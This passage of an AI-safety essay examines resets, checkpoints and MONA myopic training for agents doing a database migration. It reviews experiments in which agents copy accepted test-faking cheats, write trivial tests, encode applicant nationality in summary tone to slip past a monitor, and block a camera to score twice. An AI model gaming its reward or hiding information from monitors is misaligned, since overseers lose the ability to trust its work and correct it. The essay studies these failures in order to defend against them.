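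Drexler argued in 2019 that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. The incident counts against this for copies of one model that can all write to the same place. It is weaker evidence about services from different developers with no shared storage, which is closer to what he proposed.

Researchers had already noticed that a system with a short-term task can have a longer-term incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) describe an article recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It can improve its score by learning about its users, as its designers intend, or by changing them, for example by making their tastes narrower and easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it were not there. A change in the learning algorithm or in how the system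 is trained can reveal a hidden incentive, and the system may then begin to act on it.

Even when an operator keeps each episode short, the surrounding process can have a longer horizon. Suppose the company compares whole migrations and keeps the handover notes and agent settings that led to the best results. Each instance works on only 24 steps, but the selection favors whatever helps over all 240. If notes that influence later instances in unwanted ways also improve the final score, the company will tend to keep them, even if no instance planned it.

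### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on how bad behaviour passes between runs. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is scored. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Vaid told the agents not to give the tests any special treatment and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

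Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submitted code, labelled by whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Two of the experiments come close to comparing a pause with a reset. In each, an agent solved one problem with a record that either contained an accepted cheat or was empty. It then moved on to a second problem, always with an empty record.

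| Who solved the second problem | Cheated after an accepted cheat in the first | Cheated after an empty record in the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| A fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

Most of the habit disappeared when the conversation was reset. With 168 agents in each group, the remaining seven-point difference could be chance. This is good evidence for resets, because the fresh agents still had notes to work from.

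However, the fresh agents started with an empty record, while a real handover usually includes the work so far. If that work contains an accepted cheat, the next instance is in the same position as the agents that copied one 94 percent of the time. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt. A new instance that finds a shortcut in its predecessor's scripts may therefore be at least as likely to repeat it as the predecessor would be.

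Work that the reviewer accepts also becomes a precedent. If the engineer misses a script that fakes a test result, later instances may treat it as an approved method. Rejecting the script helps, but later instances may still copy it if it stays in the files. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. When a cheat had first been accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would stop the spread. Until someone runs that test, it seems safer to remove the work and state plainly what the next instance must not do.

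After a warning from an honest agent, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 percent copied one that the record had already labelled as accepted. Engineers should therefore settle any doubts before approving an episode, because a correction at the next checkpoint may come too late.

In networks of 256 agents, cheating depended heavily on what the agents could see at the time. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over four rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when the same networks received a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

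Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test. Copying a shortcut is also much simpler than continuing a secret plan. The models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Giving the next episode to a model from a different developer might therefore break a chain of bad behaviour, but the system would be less useful if that model were worse at the task.

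### Does misbehaviour grow with the length of a run?

If agents became less faithful to their instructions the longer they worked, short episodes would protect against more than deliberate plans. Researchers call this tendency goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. The agent received a goal, such as maximising profit, and then managed a portfolio while emails and news articles pushed it towards a competing goal, such as reducing carbon emissions. The main measure was

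drift = share of money invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

If an agent normally puts 80 percent of its money into suitable stocks but only 60 percent under pressure, its drift is 0.2. When the goal was profit and the instructions only stated it, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across the four models. Telling them firmly that profit was their only goal reduced drift in every model. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then stuck to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

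The effect of length was clearest when agents first had to pursue a temporary goal. The longer they had pursued it, the worse they were at returning to the original one. Arike and colleagues link this to a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context, such as buying a kind of stock the agent has already bought twenty times.

Newer models largely avoid the simplest form of goal drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more recent models, and all except the old GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a second version of the test, more models failed to recover after 32 steps of a temporary goal than after 16.

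So what the context contains now seems to matter more than its length. A reset removes the history of drift that a pause would preserve, unless the handover includes the old transcript. An operator should be wary of giving a fresh instance the complete log to save it time. A log it can search when necessary may be safer.

Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent's instructions change but its history does not. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its instructions to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did the version of Sonnet that reasons at length. The researchers didn't announce the change, so an engineer who explains it in a message should get better results. Still, after a major change of plan, resetting the agent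 is a more dependable way to make it follow the new one.

An agent that drifts from its goal cannot carry out a long deceptive plan, so reducing drift also removes an accidental safeguard. As agents get better at staying on a goal, the case for short episodes depends less on drift and more on the possibility that an agent will persistently pursue the wrong goal.

### Wandering or purposeful failures

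Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask which kind of failure long runs produce. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, as when it gives the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. One measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error, so a value near 1 means that the failures follow no consistent pattern.

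Across science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, failures became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. The pattern remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate, so it isn't just a result of harder tasks taking longer. They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

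This weakens the case for very short protective limits and strengthens the case for ordinary checkpoints. Reviews, second attempts and votes can correct incoherent failures. Averaging several attempts reduced variance as theory predicts, though the researchers note that this is impractical when an agent's actions in the world can't be undone. In the migration, the agent could work on a copy of the database for most of the project.

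Purposeful error can grow even as incoherent error makes up a larger share of the total. Suppose total error is 10 on short tasks, including 4 from variance, and 30 on long tasks, including 21 from variance. Incoherence rises from 40 to 70 percent, but the consistent part also grows, from 6 to 9. The study used tasks with clear right answers, where training had presumably rewarded the right thing. Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to dominate when the training objective is wrong, and for that reason they consider reward hacking a relatively more important problem.

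The July incident fits that exception. Hundreds of agents spent days working toward the common goal of satisfying a scoring program. OpenAI also found that some agents took bigger risks as they used more reasoning effort. But the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents may have misbehaved because they had a long time, because they had no honest way to succeed, or both.

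A limit on effort per task and permission to give up would address both causes. This should reduce usefulness only slightly, since it would mostly stop work on tasks the agent was not going to solve anyway. The company would lose the occasional late success on a very hard problem, which matters more in research than in a database migration.

### What each extra protection costs

The formula for spacing reviews gives a rough estimate of how much extra work each protection adds to the migration. The table uses the earlier assumptions, including a checkpoint every 24 steps and six steps of relearning after each reset. Stripped notes, which contain only the original instructions, the acceptance conditions, a list of finished work and the test results, are assumed to double the relearning to twelve steps. Rereading one step of the record takes a twentieth as much effort as doing the step.

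| Arrangement | What it takes from a hidden plan | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Long unexamined stretches | 14% |
| Pauses, and a review of the whole record halfway and at the end | Also the cover of steps that look harmless one at a time | 21% |
| Pauses, and a review of the whole record at every checkpoint | The same, but sooner | 37% |
| Resets with full notes | Long unexamined stretches, and memory outside the notes and files | 39% |
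| Resets with stripped notes | Also most of the room for messages to later instances | 64% |

Of the options in the table, reviewing the whole record twice gains the most for the time it takes. It adds about seven points and addresses the main weakness of checkpoints, which is that nobody sees the episodes together. Reviewing the whole record at every checkpoint would take much longer, because the engineer would read the early work ten times. When reading the whole record, the engineer should ask why each script has its access.

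Resets reduce usefulness more, and stripping the notes adds another 25 points to the loss. The table also leaves out new faults, such as a damaged date column, which become more likely when the notes omit the reasons for unusual choices. As a compromise, the agent can write down its reasons and the engineer can read them before the next instance does, though the engineer may still fail to recognise a message in them.

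None of these arrangements fully deals with changed files or with the shared dispositions of copies. The next instance needs the database and the scripts to continue the work. Changing the dispositions is a task for training, with methods such as MONA, which rewards an agent's steps without regard to their later results.

If the migration is worth ten times what the agent's work costs, resets with stripped notes reduce its net value by about 7 percent, and pauses with two full reviews reduce it by about 2 percent. If it is worth only twice as much, the losses are 64 and 21 percent. Companies can afford the strictest protection on their most valuable work and will be most tempted to drop it on low-value, routine jobs. An agent with its own plans could also use those jobs if they give it access to important systems, so the operator should choose the protection based on what the agent can access.

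## Training on short episodes

Pausing or resetting an agent does not change the goals it acquired in training. If training gave the migration agent a tendency to seek control over the customer records, it will have that tendency in all ten episodes. Some researchers therefore want developers to train systems on shorter stretches of work, so that the systems never learn to work towards rewards far in the future.

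### Rewarding the result or the step

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a person or a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model to make choices that led to high scores more likely and choices that led to low scores less likely. Because nobody has to show the model how to do the task, it can find methods its developers never thought of, including ways to score well without doing the task.

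The developer can train the migration agent with outcome reward or process reward. With outcome reward, the agent gets one score, such as the share of test queries that return the right answer, when the new database is finished, and training applies that score to all 240 steps. With process reward, an overseer judges each step separately, for instance by asking whether a script is a sensible way to convert the records.

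Ought (2022), the organisation behind the programmers' relay, argued for supervising how an AI system works rather than only the outcomes it produces. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for the same kind of reason. Training on outcomes is impractical for a thirty-year policy forecast, because nobody can wait for the result. Where outcomes can be measured, a capable system may eventually find it easier to tamper with the measure than to do well. Ought proposed dividing long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, then training on human examples and judgements of the short tasks.

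Ought also foresaw that developers might not do this, because they can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training the whole system towards that measure. After such training, the parts no longer have a meaning of their own. Image recognition and language processing had already moved to this kind of training.

The idea goes back at least to 2014, when Paul Christiano proposed agents that act on an overseer's approval. Its name, "process supervision", has since become ambiguous. David Lindner of Google DeepMind said in episode 43 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025) that the term now usually means rewarding individual steps but still training the model to maximize the sum of those rewards. A model trained this way can still gain by taking a step that looks acceptable now and leads to more reward later in a way nobody would have approved.

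### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Lindner and his co-workers removed that possibility. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It is easiest to see by comparing what three kinds of training maximise when the model chooses step i:

| Training | What it maximises at step i |
|---|---|
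| Ordinary | rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … up to the last step |
| Purely myopic | rᵢ |
| MONA | rᵢ + aᵢ |

Here rᵢ is the reward for step i itself. The later rewards in the first row are expected values, and γ (gamma) is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. The last row adds aᵢ, the overseer's approval.

Purely myopic training would produce a poor migration agent. Reading the old database's documentation earns no reward by itself, so the agent would have no reason to learn to do it. An overseer's approval supplies the missing reward. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how much a step improves the prospects for the rest of the job, without seeing how the job turns out. The agent still learns to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they should help.

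A step in MONA is any stretch of work that gets its own score, so one episode of the migration could count as a step. In Lindner's example, the developer might let a research agent work for an hour and then ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current state and its own reward and approval, which includes impressing the overseer. They also prove that MONA finds the best possible plan if the approval equals each step's true long-term value under that plan. If the approval instead equals the value under a human expert's way of working, the agent does at least as well as the expert. How useful the agent can become therefore depends largely on how well the overseer can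 foresee the long-term value of each step.

### How a model learns to cheat in two steps

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, had to solve programming problems such as sorting a list of numbers. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the expected output. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The first copy then wrote the program, and its reward for the program was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much. The set-up imitates work in which people rely on an AI system to help evaluate its own work.

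Suppose the agent can write either thorough tests or trivial ones. Apart from the one-tenth weight, the figures in this table are invented.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Expected reward for the program | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.80 | 1.09 |

Under ordinary training, the cheat develops as follows:

1. The agent happens to write trivial tests in some of its attempts.
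2. Almost any program passes them, so those attempts earn a total of 1.09 instead of 0.80.
3. Training credits the whole total to both steps, which makes trivial tests more likely next time.
4. Once trivial tests are common, a program that does nothing except pass them earns as much as a real solution, or more if it is shorter.

At the first step, MONA compares 0.10 with 0.09, so thorough tests become more likely. At the second step, the agent faces thorough tests, and the natural way to pass them is to write a program that really sorts the list.

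The real agents behaved much like this. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent wrote the same test ten times, checking that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came back in order, and then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent submitted a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs of each kind, the ordinary agents scored higher on the tests they wrote themselves, while the MONA agents scored higher on good tests that neither had seen. Both kinds of agent tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

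Filan pointed out that if the scorer judged only correctness, trivial tests would earn as much as thorough ones, and MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably favoured better tests slightly, as a person would, and said the team had not tried a scorer without that preference. In the table, the protection depends on a difference of a hundredth of a point. But ordinary training used the same scorer and still produced the cheat, so MONA does not need an overseer who can detect the plan. It probably does need an overseer who slightly prefers the honest step, or a model that already tends towards honesty. The researchers also made the agents artificially bad at programming at the start by telling the model to write incorrect solutions, so that training had something to improve.

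### Loans and a blocked camera

The second experiment resembles a reset with a handover. The agent read a loan application, wrote a summary without the applicant's nationality, and then used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. In the invented data, Welsh applicants always deserved the loan and English applicants never did, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer only 70 percent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and one that used it could average 1.

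The MONA agents scored about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored well above that, even though a monitor that read every summary found almost no mention of nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores did not. The ordinary agents had conveyed nationality through the tone of their summaries. They described a Welsh teacher with $355 a year left after expenses as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but an otherwise identical English applicant as having "very little disposable income".

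At first, the slanted summaries also swayed a copy of the model that had no training on the task. Later, the agents found a way to write and read the summaries that worked better for them than for the copy. Giving the next episode to a different model might therefore weaken such a code, but would not necessarily break it.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. Handover notes can evidently contain hidden messages even when nobody has punished open ones.

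The third experiment used a simulated four-by-four grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each move loses 0.01. A camera pointed at the hole ends the run when it detects a box going in, because the designers want only one. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The table shows how often neural-network agents did this by the end of training. The figures come from the team's released data, as reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026).

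| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Scored once, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The overseer in this version was perfect, since its approval came from a program that already knew the intended solution. In a simpler version without a neural network, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval. This hurt performance, but they could recover it by training the agent for rewards several steps ahead instead of one. When this horizon was too long, the agent began to block the camera. The horizon could safely be longer when blocking the camera took more boxes. A developer training a migration agent also has to choose a horizon, but doesn't know how many steps the shortest cheat takes, so has to guess and err toward a shorter one.

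MONA also eliminated camera blocking in an agent that always did it at the start of training. This matters because developers would usually apply MONA to models that have already had a lot of training.

Under MONA, the loan agent could lose up to 60 percent of the possible reward, and the box-pushing agent lost roughly half. But in both cases the lost reward came from conduct the designers had ruled out, and the programming agent did its intended job better. The experiments deliberately used rewards that didn't fully match the designers' purpose, so they provide little evidence about how much usefulness would be lost in a task where the reward is accurate. A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but it didn't, so the experiment couldn't test whether MONA prevents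 collusion.

### What the overseer has to see in advance

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by giving each loan summary to an unchanging copy of the model and basing approval on how well the copy did. The agent learned to slant its summaries again, this time to steer the copy. For the same reason, a developer cannot score an early migration script by how well the rest of the migration goes. Final results are often the best evidence of ordinary mistakes, but the developer can still test the script itself.

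The agent also misses good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise. The standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example exaggerates the loss. Lee thought hard about the move rather than dismissing it, and people can often make sense of a strange opening by looking about ten moves ahead. Lindner added that he often recognises an excellent research proposal he could not have written. An agent trained on such judgements could become better than its judges. Filan suggested measuring this by training a Go program on the approval of a program that plays like a good amateur, and seeing how far the trained program surpasses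 amateur level. The experiment would be valuable because Go games have a clear winner.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. Some of the programming agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned a stored answer, though the penalty for long code discouraged this. An agent can also flatter the overseer in one step. Lindner recommends using the longest step in which the model could not do catastrophic harm or set up something people cannot reverse. This applies the protective review interval to training. Reviewers who miss most silent defects would also reward many of them during training, so poor oversight does more lasting damage there than at a checkpoint.

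Training requires a huge number of judgements, which Lindner expects will probably cost more than MONA saves in computing. Developers would therefore want a model to supply most of the approval. Heath tried this in the camera world, replacing the perfect overseer with simple statistical models that had learned from examples. The best agent never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most results come from a single run, so they don't show that learned approval has to be useless. They don't show that it is safe either, because an agent that rarely succeeds has little opportunity to cheat.

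Heath's figures for the original agents confirm what Farquhar and colleagues published, but they are not an independent replication because they use the same data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, lists MONA among the remedies for deceptive agents. Lindner said in 2025 that he most wanted to see MONA tested in a realistic setting, but there still seems to be no published test on an agent that does long, practical work.

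### Developers are moving towards longer training

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still notice and correct most cheating. That judgement now looks less sound, because OpenAI missed warning signs before the July 2026 incident.

Earlier chatbots were trained fairly myopically. People typically rated one response at a time, which Lindner considers already close to MONA. Agents are trained on much longer stretches. According to *RECAP* (2026), recent methods for long tasks typically give the whole run a single reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and credit it to every action and to the summaries an agent writes when its context window fills up. *RECAP* objects to this on practical grounds, because so much happens after each summary that the final result is weak evidence of whether the summary was good.

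*CompactionRL* (2026) applies this kind of training to GLM-4.5-Air, an open model. When the reward covered the summaries as well as the actions, the summaries became longer and more detailed, and the agent needed fewer tool calls than when the reward covered only the actions. This should help operators who use resets, because a model trained this way should write better handovers. But the loan experiment used the same arrangement, in which one stage writes a summary, a later stage acts on it, and the final result determines the reward for both. Nothing in these findings suggests that the summaries contain hidden messages, but the loan experiment suggests that a monitor looking for forbidden words would miss such messages if they were there.

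Companies that sell AI products are also training models on long tasks. *FOCUS* (2026) cites Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, among recent examples. Rewards for intermediate steps are also becoming more common because, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) explains, a single reward at the end gives the model little to learn from. Adding these rewards does not make the training myopic if the model still learns to maximise the total reward for the whole task.

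The evidence about the leading laboratories is less direct. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that the laboratories were "laser focused" on using more computing power for reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* sets out the case for giving rewards only at the end of runs millions of tokens long. Neither source is a laboratory's own account, so the length of the longest rewarded runs is uncertain.

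The kind of problem MONA addresses has appeared in ordinary training. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that coding agents learned to obtain the reference solution directly instead of solving the problem. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and found that R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning, cheated substantially more often than V3. The comparison does not separate the effect of long training runs from that of reinforcement learning in general, and some of the cheating takes only one step.

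A developer who switched to MONA would probably lose the most in programming and mathematics, where computers can check results and outcome reward has worked well. It would lose much less on research plans and policy advice, which have no reliable outcome score. METR also found models weak at such work, so developers could try myopic training there first with only a modest loss.

### Would the system care only about the short term?

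Carlsmith expects training on tasks with many sequential steps to produce long-term objectives. MONA never reinforces a model for giving up reward now to get more later, which removes one way for such objectives to develop. In the camera experiment, this kind of training even undid a multi-step strategy the agent already had.

A system trained on short episodes may still have long-term goals. Language models first learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs because people wrote the training text with later sentences in mind. Farquhar and colleagues themselves use this example to show that short-sighted training can produce behaviour with a much longer horizon.

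The reward is also consistent with more than one goal. Suppose a developer trains the migration agent on 24-step stretches and rewards each for helping the project. The agent might learn to care about doing the current stretch well, or about getting the whole database moved. Both goals produce the same behaviour in training and earn the same reward, just as an agent in Carlsmith's maze does equally well by following a green arrow or looking for the exit. Approval may even favour the longer-term goal, since the overseer rewards steps for their effect on the rest of the job. MONA would then make the agent less likely to pursue that goal by methods the overseer would not understand, which is useful, but the agent could still care about what happens after the stretch ends.

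Goals can come from other parts of training too. Lindner agreed with Filan that MONA mainly addresses bad behaviour that training rewards, not unwanted goals that a model has for other reasons. A model with such a goal could do well on every short stretch by doing good work, so the rewards would not discourage the goal. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model whose developers have given it a lasting character might pursue plans that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

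The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection in 2020, that overseers approve a step based on where they imagine it leads, and they can be wrong. In Filan's retelling, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves it, imagining that the finished book will sell well and not realising that it would be propaganda for AI. The overseer has then still rewarded the start of a long manipulative plan.

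Lindner agreed that such a plan could earn the highest approval, but he doubted that training would lead to it, because training moves in small steps and the early steps of a strange plan usually look strange. Filan gave the counterexample of a chemist AI that happens to make something mildly intoxicating. Overseers who foresee that they will enjoy it might approve it now, and small steps would then lead to stronger drugs. Lindner accepted the reasoning but thought such cases would be rare.

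They agreed that the danger is greatest when an overseer correctly predicts a good-looking result but does not see how the plan will produce it. An overseer who foresees no benefit will not reward the plan, and neither will one who understands how the benefit comes about and dislikes it. A prediction market could fail in this way, because traders in the loan experiment might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score without telling anyone why. Overseers should therefore ask for an explanation of how a step will help, and withhold approval when they can't follow it, even if every forecast is favourable.

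Lindner's side of this argument seems stronger for the near future, since the counterexamples require quite particular mistakes. The worry that a model might pick up goals from elsewhere is harder to answer. The experiments measured agents only on the tasks they had trained on, and didn't examine whether they would give up some reward now for more influence later. A developer could check this by offering a MONA-trained model that choice in a range of unfamiliar settings and comparing it with a model trained on whole runs. It would be encouraging if the MONA-trained model refused the trade, although it might do so because it recognised the test.

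The company that owns the customer records has no say in how the model was trained, because the developer decided that long before the migration began. Unless the developer says otherwise, the company should assume that a model good enough to do the migration was trained on long runs and rewarded at the end, and should set its checkpoints accordingly.
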